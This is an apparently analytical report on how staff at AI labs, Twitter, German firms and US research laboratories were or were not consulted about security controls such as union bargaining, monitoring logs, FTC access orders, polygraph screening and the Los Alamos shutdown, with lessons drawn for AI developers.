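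If the unions win, Google will have to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. These are also the only subjects named in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which the two unions used in an earlier campaign across the company's British workforce. LBC reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside collective bargaining. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now similarly argues that they may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

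The company's argument appears to be right about what the law requires, but Google could agree to discuss more than that. The ethics body, the right of refusal and the commitment on weapons would all depend on such an agreement, so winning the ballot would not by itself secure any of the four demands.

A recognised union also has some rights to be consulted. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an employer must inform the union, and consult it where appropriate, about collective redundancies and the transfer of staff to another business. The employer must do the same for training and for health and safety if the union asks.

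Health and safety here probably means the welfare of people at work, not the danger a model poses to the public. The union might get a hearing on exhausting night shifts for the engineers who watch a training run, and could bargain over their hours, but it would have no comparable right to a hearing on whether the run should go ahead. Recognition could therefore affect how a staffing control works while leaving most safety and access controls to management.

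The right to refuse work would give employees more power than any of this. It resembles the right of offshore safety representatives to stop dangerous work, except that the employee would be acting on conscience. The parties would have to word it carefully. An engineer's right to decline to build a targeting system should not let them ignore the access rules, but some employees may object on moral grounds to software that monitors their colleagues.

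The ethics body's terms would need equally careful drafting. If Google chose its members and could disregard its advice without explanation, staff would gain little more than another place to object.

Employees may have more power over the contracts than their bargaining rights suggest, because they are hard to replace. Campaigners have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop working on improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model. Staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries a lot about people leaving. A company might make concessions on ethics to keep its staff, even though no law requires it to.

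One recent concession fits this explanation. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She then disclosed that her employment contract barred her from criticising Google for life, causing an outcry among staff. Google told them it would not enforce the clause against former employees, and reportedly removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The company also said that staff could raise concerns through internal channels. Employees wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too, and by December the company was considering this, Steinhorn reports.

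This is the clearest change that staff have won in the DeepMind case, and it came within weeks of a public resignation, without a ballot. It also matters for safety, because an employee has little leverage when the company doesn't act on her warning if she can never describe it to outsiders.

Google did agree in early November to let another union, Prospect, speak to its employees across the UK, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement came days after new rules strengthened unions' access to workplaces, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. Access lets a union recruit members but gives it no right to bargain for them.

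### Employees who ask for controls

The DeepMind campaigners hope to restore a commitment that would forbid work Google is willing to do. They are asking for a stricter control, whereas a manager might hesitate to consult staff about a safety control for fear that they will try to weaken it. Clubic reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic also sought restrictions, calling for a collective slowdown in AI development.

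Their appeal is good evidence that many insiders would accept stricter limits on their industry, at least in principle, but weaker evidence of how they would behave under a particular limit. They chose to join it, so they aren't a representative sample of their colleagues, and most of them gave up little by joining compared with losing months of work. They also asked for a collective slowdown, which would restrain their competitors too. A researcher could sincerely want that and still look for a workaround if her company alone halted her project.

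Still, the appeal suggests that a company should ask staff whether a proposed control is too weak, as well as whether it is too much trouble. Engineers who want stronger safeguards may know of a gap the security department has missed. If management asks only about inconvenience, it will hear mainly from those who want exemptions.

### German works councils and monitoring software

German law gives employees a much stronger position on controls that monitor them. A works council is a body that the employees of a workplace elect to represent them, separately from any union. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination, which goes beyond consultation because the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

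Germany's Federal Labour Court has interpreted "designed to monitor" to cover any system capable of monitoring employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. In 2022 the court applied this rule to Microsoft's Office 365, which records a good deal about its users.

Access logs would normally count as well, as would software that looks for signs of an insider threat, such as an employee copying unusual files at night. An AI developer with a German works council would therefore have to negotiate before using such a system on staff there. British law gives DeepMind's London employees no equivalent right, whatever the result of their ballot.

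If the developer wants to record every time a researcher opens a file containing model weights, the council might accept the log but require the company to delete entries after 90 days unless an investigation needs them. It might also forbid managers to use the log to judge how hard people work, and ask that one of its members be present when the security team examines a named person's record. None of these conditions would stop the company from detecting a theft as it happened, but the 90-day limit could hamper an investigation into a theft discovered a year later.

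If the two sides can't agree, either may take the matter to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. The council can therefore delay a monitoring system and influence its terms, but it can't block a reasonable one indefinitely.

The right is also limited to questions that no statute or collective agreement already settles. If a law required developers to keep a particular log, the council could not bargain that requirement away, though it could still negotiate over anything the law left open. The EU's voluntary code of practice would probably leave a good deal to negotiate.

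In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to make an employer block ChatGPT. Employees were using the service through their own accounts, so the employer could not see the usage data or use it to monitor them. The result might well have been different if the company had supplied the accounts and kept the logs, as a security-conscious AI developer would want to do.

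Co-determination can be too slow when a company must act quickly. A developer that discovers that its credentials have been stolen can't wait weeks for a conciliation committee before it starts watching for intruders. The sensible course is to agree on emergency monitoring in advance, including how long it may last and who will review it afterwards.

An enforceable agreement limiting how managers use access logs could plausibly improve compliance, but this is unproven. Employees who fear that managers will use the logs for other purposes have a reason to move their work to systems that aren't logged, and a limit would remove some of that reason. A researcher could test this by comparing workarounds before and after such an agreement, or between similar offices with and without one.

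## Twitter: access controls ordered by a regulator

A regulator can impose access controls on a company without giving its staff a say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has done this twice at Twitter (now X), through consent orders in 2011 and 2022. A company accepts a consent order as part of a settlement without admitting that it broke the law, but the order is then legally binding.

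The 2022 order does not require the company to consult its employees. A few months later, Elon Musk, the new owner, told employees to give an outsider free access to the company's systems, but some of them acted to make sure the company complied with the order.

### The 2011 order

From about July 2006 to July 2009, almost every Twitter employee could reset a user's password, read private messages and send tweets in a user's name, according to the FTC's complaint (2010) against the company. A thief therefore needed only one of these employees' passwords to do the same. Wide access to OpenAI's code later made each employee's account worth stealing for a similar reason.

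In January 2009 a hacker ran a password-guessing program on Twitter's login page. After thousands of guesses, it found an administrative password, a common dictionary word in lower case. The FTC says the hacker reset several users' passwords and posted some of them on a website, and that other intruders then sent false tweets from about nine accounts. By May, hackers had gained administrative control once more.

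The settlement, which became final in March 2011, barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about how well it protected their private information. It also required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme and have an independent auditor assess the programme every other year for ten years. The FTC could seek a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation.

The FTC left the details to Twitter. Replying to a comment that its complaint did not specify enough security measures, the agency called the order "purposely flexible" and said that the safeguards had to suit the company's size, activities and the sensitivity of its data (FTC, 2011). Twitter could therefore have asked its engineers who needed which kind of access, but no document cited here shows whether it did.

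The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessment for 2017 to 2019. Its staff made inquiries, observed the controls and inspected evidence of how they worked. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter helped advertisers target users by using phone numbers and e-mail addresses that those users had supplied to secure their accounts. According to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026), Twitter discovered this itself and told the public in October 2019. PwC may have had no reason to examine how the advertising department used the data, because it was assessing the security programme.

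### The 2022 penalty and the stricter order

The government treated this use of the data as a breach of the 2011 order, because Twitter had misrepresented its privacy practices. According to the FTC, Twitter agreed in May 2022 to pay $150 million. The penalty was for the company's misuse of data, so it isn't evidence that too many employees still had access to private accounts.

The government also did not prove its case at a trial. Twitter admitted only the facts needed to give the agency jurisdiction, and neither admitted nor denied the other allegations. X now argues that the allegations were wrong, because a California appeal court held in a private lawsuit that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. The state's Supreme Court has agreed to review that case, though X says the review concerns only who is entitled to sue.

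The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 26 May 2022 was far more specific than the account the agency gave of its predecessor. Among other things, Twitter had to:

- control access to every database of user information, every system that could open a user's account, and anything that would help someone get into the internal network;
- monitor its systems for unauthorised attempts to read or copy user information;
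- assess the risks of each new product or practice involving user data before introducing it, with a full written review if the risk was material;
- make one senior officer, or a team of no more than five people, responsible for any decision to give access to user data;
- train the employees and contractors who handle the data every year, and obtain their written promise to respect the limits on its use.

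The written review must list any other safeguards that would have reduced the risk and explain why the company did not adopt each one, which is a feature of real consultation. If an engineer's suggestion reaches the reviewer, somebody therefore has to answer it with reasons. However, the order doesn't require the reviewer to ask engineers for suggestions, and the company will have fewer to answer if nobody asks.

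A signed promise shows only that an employee has heard the rule, so the order requires outside assessments, covering the first year and then every two years for two decades. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not base any finding primarily on management's word. A senior manager must also certify each year that the company has met the order's requirements and has corrected or disclosed any material breach it knows of.

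The FTC can also interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk. This lets employees speak to someone outside the management chain, but only if the agency knows whom to ask.

### Peiter Zatko's complaint

The FTC opened a new inquiry in 2022 after Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, filed a whistleblower complaint. He told Congress that the platform was a "ticking bomb of security vulnerabilities", according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024).

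His description is an allegation, and the accounts cited here include no confirmation of it by a court or the FTC. X later claimed that it has never violated the 2022 order, but this doesn't quite refute his allegation, since a company can have serious weaknesses without breaching a particular order.

As head of security, Zatko was about as well placed as any employee could be to use a senior-insider channel. He went to the authorities, which suggests he was not satisfied with what he could achieve inside the company. But we can't tell from his complaint alone whether Twitter's directors heard his warnings and rejected them, or whether executives kept the warnings from the board. If executives are filtering what reaches the board, the head of security needs a right to report to it directly. That right will achieve little when directors have already heard the warning and disagree, unless they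 must also give their reasons.

The 2022 order makes it harder for executives to filter reports, because the board must receive the written security programme and any evaluations of it at least once a quarter. This safeguard lost most of its value soon afterwards, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, dissolved the board and became the sole director. An employee who objected to one of his decisions could no longer appeal to a board independent of him.

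### The resignations of November 2022

Musk quickly dismissed staff and changed procedures, and about two-thirds of the employees left. Chief information security officer Lea Kissner and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and chief privacy officer Damien Kieran resigned the next day.

The order gave Twitter 180 days, until 22 November, to set up its new privacy and security programme. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the company lost the three people best placed to finish the work.

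FTC chair Lina Khan wrote to Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that Twitter had nobody left who was responsible for interpreting and changing data policies so that the company complied (FTC, 2024). David Roque of Ernst & Young, which was then assessing the programme, testified that the whole internal audit team and the compliance functions were gone too.

X cites the departures in its own favour, arguing that the executives who oversaw the conduct behind the 2022 order have left and that X is in effect a different company. The argument has some merit, because new management shouldn't have to answer forever for the old management's advertising system. But a privacy chief knows which promises the company has made and where it is likely to break them, and replacing that knowledge takes time.

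The losses also weakened the annual certification. Whoever signs it must have personal knowledge of the facts or reasonably rely on experts who do. With the old experts gone, a new manager might have to rely on engineers to vouch for systems they had built, and they would be poor judges of their own mistakes. X says it has submitted every certification the order requires.

Kieran told FTC lawyers that the company introduced Twitter Blue, its paid subscription, without the privacy and security review that most product changes received. This may not have violated the order's new rules on reviews, because Twitter had until 22 November to set up the required process. Kieran left before then, so he was probably describing a breach of the company's own process.

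### The instruction to give an outsider full access

In December Musk invited several journalists to examine internal records of how Twitter's previous managers had moderated content, and the resulting stories became known as the Twitter Files. One of the journalists, Bari Weiss, tweeted that they had "broad and expanding access to Twitter's files", and another described their access as unfiltered. FTC staff asked the company whether the journalists could see users' private messages and personal details.

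Their access was narrower than the tweets implied. According to Khan's letter, Musk had reportedly told staff to give an outsider "full access to everything at Twitter". Staff assigned this person a company laptop and an internal account, and the plan was to give them more privileges than an ordinary employee had. Longtime security employees then stepped in because they feared the arrangement would expose private information and violate the order.

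Andrew Sayler, the director of security engineering, and Seth Wilson, another senior security official, said in sworn interviews that they declined to give Weiss direct access. Instead, they had employees search the systems on the journalists' behalf. Wilson called this a "safer alternative" that let the journalists get details for their stories without exposing users' information.

Khan concluded that Musk had directed his staff to do something that would have violated the FTC's order, and that the order had worked because the staff took steps to protect users. This is the agency's view, and no court has ruled on it. Khan was also defending the FTC's investigation to a committee that accused the agency of harassing Musk, so she had a reason to show that the order had done some good. Her letter attributes Musk's words to deposition testimony, but the footnote cites a newspaper article.

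The main facts are nevertheless fairly well supported. Sayler and Wilson gave similar accounts under oath, and the FTC accepted that the journalists had not had direct access, a finding more favorable to the company than the tweets were.

X argues instead that the FTC used the order to interrogate it about journalists and punish dissent. It points out that the agency asked it to identify every journalist who had received access and to explain why. Those questions did go beyond which data the journalists could open. Khan replies that the company understood the inquiry to be about user information, answered it on that basis, and heard nothing more about it once FTC staff learned what had happened. Both accounts can be right, since a question can have a legitimate purpose and still be too broad.

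### Why the security staff succeeded once

The same security team failed to stop a different plan that autumn. Sayler said the team warned Musk that selling verified status would probably lead to impersonation, and that Musk ignored the warning. He said the impersonations largely happened as the team had predicted.

The two episodes came close together and involved the same owner and many of the same people. One difference is that in December the security staff could cite a legal order. Their warning about impersonation had been a forecast, which Musk could consider and reject. When they objected to the outsider's access, they could say that the company had already promised the government not to allow it, an argument an employee can make without persuading the boss that the rule is wise.

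Another difference is that someone on the staff had to create the accounts and grant the privileges, so the security team could withhold its help, whereas Musk could launch a subscription without the team's agreement. If this difference mattered more than the order did, a company should be careful about letting executives grant themselves access without anyone else's involvement.

The employees also gave Musk much of what he wanted, because the journalists wrote their stories and he did not have to back down publicly. If the employees had refused outright, they might have been fired, and someone less careful might have carried out the instruction.

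Fear of punishment may also have helped, since breaches of the order could lead to large fines or even charges against individuals, and a court had convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a hack. The available evidence is not enough to separate the effect of that fear from that of the employees' professional standards or respect for the law.

None of the accounts suggests that Twitter had consulted these employees about the order. The episode is evidence that staff will sometimes protect a control they had no part in choosing, if they understand it and the law supports them. It is weak evidence about employees in general, because these employees' job was to protect data. A product engineer rushing to launch a subscription might have seen the same order as an obstacle.

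This kind of protection is also fragile. At Twitter, it depended on a few people who knew the order and were still at the company after most of their colleagues had left. Sayler left that same month. At an AI developer, a safety framework that California law makes enforceable could give staff a similar argument against an executive who wants to move quickly, but only if someone who knows what the framework says is involved in the decision.

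### The attempt to end the order

X first asked a federal court to end the order in July 2023, and also asked it to rein in an investigation that X called "tainted by bias" (Fortune, 2023). The court refused, in a ruling that the House Judiciary Committee (2024) dates to 16 November 2023.

On 15 May 2026 the company petitioned the FTC itself to set the order aside, or at least end it by the close of the year. It says that compliance has cost nearly $17 million, or roughly $4 million a year, and that the order takes engineers away from AI work at a group of companies that includes xAI. X says its privacy and security programmes would continue without the order, because other laws require much the same things. If so, ending the order would save X only the cost of the extra assessments, records and letters, because it would still have to pay for the controls.

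The best evidence that X now complies comes from FTI Consulting, which became the assessor after Ernst & Young resigned in early 2023. FTI reviewed documents, interviewed staff and tested controls. According to X, which quotes the assessment in a partly redacted petition, FTI found no material breach in the two years to May 2025. None of the AI developers has published this much about its own access controls. But those two years began well after December 2022, when the company came very close to a violation, if Khan's account is right. The finding therefore doesn't support X's broader claim that it has never committed even a "near violation".

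The change of assessor also raises a question about independence. Roque testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before his firm had started work, and that the agency had told the firm which procedures to carry out. X selected these passages of his testimony, and the FTC could reasonably insist on thorough tests of a company that had allegedly broken an earlier order. Still, feeling pressure to find faults compromises an assessor's independence as much as feeling pressure to overlook them.

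The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition by 2 July. Privacy groups opposed it and 12 states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). In a letter dated 22 July, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), a group of senators urged the agency to reject the petition, arguing that Musk knew about Twitter's record and its legal obligations when he bought the company.

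There was no public sign of a decision by late October 2026. The FTC had only two members that summer, and Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy* explains that it can't act if they disagree. A split vote would presumably leave the order in place. Unless the FTC changes it, the order runs until at least May 2042.

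## United States research laboratories: scientists under security screening

Research scientists are a harder test for a security rule than the Twitter employees who protected users' data for a living, because the rule usually gets in the way of the work the scientists were hired to do. Scientists are also used to open discussion and, like AI researchers, can often find jobs elsewhere. Between 1999 and 2009, the US government and its contractors imposed or considered new controls on four groups of scientists, and consulted some groups much more than others.

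### Lie-detector tests at the weapons laboratories

In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Energy Department's laboratories. The department responded in March 1999 with its first programme of polygraph screening. A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions, and an examiner looks for unusually strong reactions to some of them. Screening means testing people whom nobody suspects of a particular offence. Most of the positions the programme covered belonged to people who already had their jobs and security clearances, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

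The planned scale of the programme changed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* gives these figures:

| Date | Plan | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1999 | First screening programme | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department's proposed rule | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Act of Congress | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy secretary's view of what was enough | 800 |
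| September 2003 | Deputy secretary's estimate under the existing policy | Potentially well over 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Deputy secretary's proposal | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | Final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

The August 1999 proposal extended the polygraph tests to contractors' employees, including the laboratories' scientists. The department consulted them properly, at least at first. It held hearings in September at Livermore, Sandia, Los Alamos and Washington, where 87 people spoke, and it received 105 written comments. Many argued that polygraph screening has no scientific validity.

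On 5 October, before the Department of Energy had replied, a new law required it to test everyone in certain high-risk programmes. The department concluded in the preamble to its final rule, *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), that it was no longer free to accept objections to screening itself. Halfway through, the consultation had therefore lost any influence over its main question, whether to test at all, although scientists could still influence how the tests worked. The department may have been sincere when it opened the hearings.

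On the remaining questions the department answered objections in writing, with reasons, and changed several things:

- It exempted people whose medical condition or medication would prevent a proper test.
- It dropped a proposed exemption for presidential appointees who had passed a full FBI background check.
- It added a further review of the list of positions, to prevent unfair targeting.
- It published a plan identifying the first positions for testing and promised to review the programme after 12 months.

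The change on presidential appointees placed little burden on the department and removed an obvious grievance among scientists, that political superiors with the same access did not have to take the test.

Other replies from the department were less convincing. Commenters had suggested alternatives ranging from monitoring bank accounts to "an open dialogue with lab employees on how to improve security". The department replied that using such measures widely would intrude too far into employees' lives. That is a fair objection to monitoring bank accounts, but it hardly applies to discussing security with employees. The department had also called the tests voluntary because it could not force anyone to take one. Many commenters pointed out that they could lose access to their work if they refused.

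*Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a study by senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that polygraph tests could accurately separate subversives from everyone else. It is dated 21 October, more than two weeks after the new law.

Scientists succeeded more quickly outside the formal procedure. The Associated Press's *Nuclear Lab Polygraph Quotas Are Cut Sharply* (1999) reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, under pressure from scientists and members of Congress, had cut the number of planned polygraph tests from more than 5,000 to about 1,000. The Congressional Research Service gives the figures as 3,000 and 800, and also links the cut to protests by laboratory employees. But Congress did not reduce the legal requirement to match, and in 2000 it extended the programme again.

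The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the evidence under a contract with the department and largely agreed with the scientists. It found that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but that screening is almost certainly less accurate because the questions are vaguer. It also stressed that spies are rare. Suppose the department tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies, and the test is right about 90% of spies and 90% of loyal employees. (The American Polygraph Association claims 80% to 98% accuracy.) The test would catch nine spies and wrongly flag 999 loyal employees, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be spies. Examiners could require a stronger reaction before flagging anyone, but would then miss more spies.

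The council accepted that screening might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions. It thought these benefits depended on people believing the test works, which is a problem in a laboratory with many physicists who believe it doesn't. A House intelligence committee panel reported in 2000 that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph, but still considered the test essential to catching spies, as one tool among several.

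Even after the review, the department proposed in April 2003 to keep its policy. Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman objected, and in September the deputy secretary recommended a much smaller programme. The Department of Energy (2005) formally proposed significant reductions. After another round of public comments, the final rule of 2006 went further and ended routine screening. It kept some random tests and tests for specific causes, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power. Under the new policy, nobody would lose access solely because of a polygraph result.

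The scientists won most of their argument seven years after the hearings. They had raised the technical objection in 1999, but management and Congress had reason to discount it because few people want to take a lie-detector test. The objection carried more weight after independent experts examined it, particularly as Congress had told the department to take the experts' findings into account. An AI developer that suspects its researchers of self-interest could likewise ask an outsider to check their claim that a control doesn't work, preferably before the control takes effect.

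There is much less evidence about compliance. Fox News' *Energy Department Ends Polygraph Tests for High Security Workers* describes "intense resentment" of the tests among laboratory scientists, and critics said the programme kept good scientists away. The histories of the programme cited here don't count refusals or resignations. Few people may have refused openly, given what they stood to lose. A better measure of the harm would be whether resentful scientists became less willing to report security problems, but nobody seems to have tested that.

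### The shutdown of Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the laboratory's director, G. Peter Nanos, a retired admiral, stopped all work except what managers designated as critical.

Nanos consulted senior officials of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversaw it. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, is the fullest account and does not mention that anyone consulted the scientists before the decision. NNSA's local manager had earlier discussed a series of smaller shutdowns at individual facilities, but he and the laboratory's management had not agreed on a plan.

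Most of the work Nanos stopped was not dangerous, though a director who fears another injury can't wait for a comment period before acting. Within days, managers sorted the laboratory's activities into 384 groups and rated 341 of them (89%) as low risk, including administration and unclassified computing. Almost all of these resumed by mid-August. The last of the hazardous work did not return to normal until May 2005.

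Staff had more influence over the restart. Teams assessed their own activities and listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, of which they had to resolve 430 before going back to work. The list may have included both concerns that were new to management and familiar complaints that now had a deadline. The laboratory collected a great deal of information in a few months that it could have asked for earlier without stopping work.

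Managers also allowed exceptions for urgent work, under special federal oversight. Some weapons scientists moved tests to other laboratories and continued them under those laboratories' safety rules. Management had approved this, though the auditors describe it as working around the shutdown. Scientists with real deadlines therefore had a legitimate way to meet them, which is a sensible feature of any pause.

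Investigators found that the two disks reported missing at Los Alamos had never existed. Someone had created inventory numbers for them in advance, and two employees later falsified an inventory sheet to hide the mistake. The laboratory admitted that the mystery might have ended quickly without the falsification, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), Energy Department investigators accepted that the laboratory had lost no secrets but found severe security weaknesses, and the department cut the university's $8.7 million management fee by $5.1 million. Many scientists treated the incident as a false alarm, but the department had reason for concern, since an inventory that staff are willing to falsify can't show whether a real disk is missing. An AI developer's access records would be unreliable in the same way if engineers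 tidied them before an audit.

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and the federal agency estimated an upper limit of $370 million. The laboratory counted only the work that had stopped, whereas the agency counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity had resumed. GAO gives the example of a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000 that had resumed the low-risk 40% of its work. The laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown there, while the agency would count the full $10,000.

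GAO thought neither total was accurate. Staff had no separate timesheet code for shutdown work until January 2005, and the laboratory said that correcting the previous three months' timesheets would take more than 16,000 hours. An AI developer that wants to know what a pause costs should therefore set up a separate code on the first day.

A narrower control cost far less. On 23 July the Energy Department told all sites with similar classified disks to stop using them until each site had counted and secured its disks. Almost all sites resumed within six weeks, and the sites outside Los Alamos reported total costs of about $13 million. Those sites had not had the same run of accidents as Los Alamos, so the comparison doesn't prove that a disk count would have been enough there.

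Many scientists were as furious about what Nanos said as about what he did. He had called them "cowboys and buttheads", according to Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005). The laboratory suspended 23 people over the two incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab*, and then fired four of them. Colleagues collected money for legal costs, and employees set up a blog where many later applauded Nanos's resignation as director.

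Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, publicly objected that Nanos, the director, had closed the laboratory when investigations had barely begun (*Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian 2004). He and a colleague used their idle time to compare safety records, and he told Physics Today that Los Alamos had led comparable Energy Department laboratories in safety since 2000 (*LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*, 2004). He thought it might have been useful to spend one day on safety and another on security.

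However, the laboratory's own count of reportable incidents rose from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the shutdown. Both this and Holian's comparison could be true, because a laboratory's record can get worse and still be better than its peers', and the count included security and environmental problems as well as injuries. Still, Nanos could have asked for evidence like Holian's comparison before he told the whole staff that their culture was at fault.

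Laboratory officials told the auditors that the trouble came from a long-standing attitude that the precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, rather than from a lack of rules or training. An internal task force had told management in 2001 that employees saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science. The officials may have been right about the attitude, but some requirements may also have been excessive, and GAO did not try to establish how many were.

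The shutdown did not end the rule-breaking. GAO lists at least three serious safety incidents in which people ignored procedures after the shutdown began. In March 2005, several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off their safety equipment. In June, just after the shutdown officially ended, two employees inhaled acid fumes, and one of them went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks. Three incidents are too few to show whether compliance had improved or worsened. The seven-week delay is more worrying, because an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over an accident has a strong reason to hide the next one, though that may not have been this employee's reason.

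Nanos announced his resignation in May 2005. Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future* reports that many scientists were by then thinking of early retirement. The university lost the contract to run the laboratory in June 2006. According to a later GAO report, the Energy Department had decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, so the shutdown was not the original cause of the loss.

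The controls on disks remained after the director left. During the shutdown the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and similar items and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central stores, where security specialists counted them every day. In February 2005 the federal agency allowed weekly counts instead. The central stores were probably the most useful result of the episode, because scientists no longer had to keep track of the disks themselves and the control depended less on their patience with paperwork.

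### Background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, and the university Caltech runs it and employs its staff. In 2004, after a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission, the president ordered uniform identification standards for federal and contract employees. The Commerce Department carried out the order by requiring a standard background check for contract employees with long-term access to federal sites. JPL told its staff that anyone who failed to complete the check would lose access and face dismissal by Caltech, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, *NASA v. Nelson, 562 U.S. ___, 131 S. Ct. 746 (2011)* (2011).

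Twenty-eight employees of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sued in 2007 over government background checks. Many of them had worked there for decades without one, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). The checks covered even low-risk jobs, and many JPL employees do pure research on subjects such as the history of star formation.

None of the accounts of the case cited here describes anyone asking the scientists for their views before the rule took effect. By the time the order had passed from the president through two departments or agencies to Caltech, their employer, Caltech may have had little left to consult them about, because it could not have exempted an astronomer from a government-wide standard.

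An appeals court temporarily blocked the checks in 2007, but on 19 January 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the employees by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), the Court held that the checks did not violate any constitutional right the employees might have to keep personal information private. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules NASA background checks are constitutional* (2011) explains that the government did not have to show that its questions were "necessary" or the least restrictive way to achieve its aims. Six justices supported this reasoning, while Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result.

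A lawsuit is a poor substitute for consultation. The scientists' practical complaint was that people in low-risk jobs did not need such checks. A consultation could have considered that complaint directly, but the Court had to decide only whether the Constitution allowed the government to ask its questions. The ruling took more than three years and gave NASA no reason to drop a question it did not need.

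These accounts also don't report how many employees completed the check after the ruling, or how many left instead. The number of plaintiffs can't be used to estimate either figure, because others may have disliked the check but not enough to sue their employer's main customer. Completion may well have been high, since a missing form is easy to detect and the penalty was dismissal. Tyler and Blader found that monitoring and punishment work comparatively well for ordinary compliance of this kind.

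### Screening for work with dangerous pathogens

Biologists need government approval to work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most closely because someone could use them as weapons. The government tightened access to these agents after the anthrax letters of 2001. Approval lasted five years, during which a person's circumstances or state of mind could change. The government therefore asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, how to reduce the danger from insiders without holding back research.

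The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) held consultations before finalising its advice. Its working group presented preliminary findings in December 2008. NSABB (2008) described an "optimal" reliability programme that would apply to everyone who needed unescorted access to select agents. The board held a day-long public consultation on 3 April 2009, according to the agenda (NSABB, 2009), and discussed a draft report on 29 April. It issued the final report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (NSABB, 2009), in May.

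This sequence was better than the one scientists at Los Alamos or JPL got. But the board had only 26 days between the consultation and the discussion of its draft, which is little time to consider objections and revise a policy.

Researchers also had input before the public meeting. Dennis Kasper, a professor of microbiology at Harvard, chaired both the board and its working group. Scientists like him have an interest in light regulation of their field, so a board of this kind needs members without that interest.

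The draft warned that an overly burdensome programme could discourage responsible scientists from working with select agents, while weak security could leave the country open to people who wanted to misuse those agents (NSABB, 2009). The findings from December already said that the programme should not impede science, so the people who spoke in April at most reinforced a concern about burden that the board had from the start.

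A committee of the National Academies examined the same problem that year and noted that researchers were anxious that further screening would make it harder to attract and keep good staff. It argued that procedures which make research harder without making it more secure reduce security overall. Fewer people would then work on vaccines and treatments, which the board's draft called the best defence against an outbreak or an attack. This argument is stronger for pathogens than for a company's source code, but it applies to some extent at an AI developer whose safety researchers can't access the models they are supposed to test.

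The committee also thought that screening would be incomplete unless laboratory staff helped to reduce the risks. A colleague might notice a breakdown that occurs between background checks, which take place every five years. The control therefore depends partly on researchers' cooperation. If they think the reporting system is unfair, they may not report a troubled colleague for fear of ending a career over a misunderstanding.

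The board took up the same idea in a second report, which the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* summarises. The report covered leadership, hiring and day-to-day management. It also discussed two practices that individual institutions might find useful, video monitoring and the "two-person rule", under which nobody works with an agent alone. The board wanted institutions to assess whether each measure worked and what unintended effects it had. For instance, a two-person rule could double the staff time for a simple task, and staff at a short-handed laboratory might be tempted to sign in a second person who isn't there.

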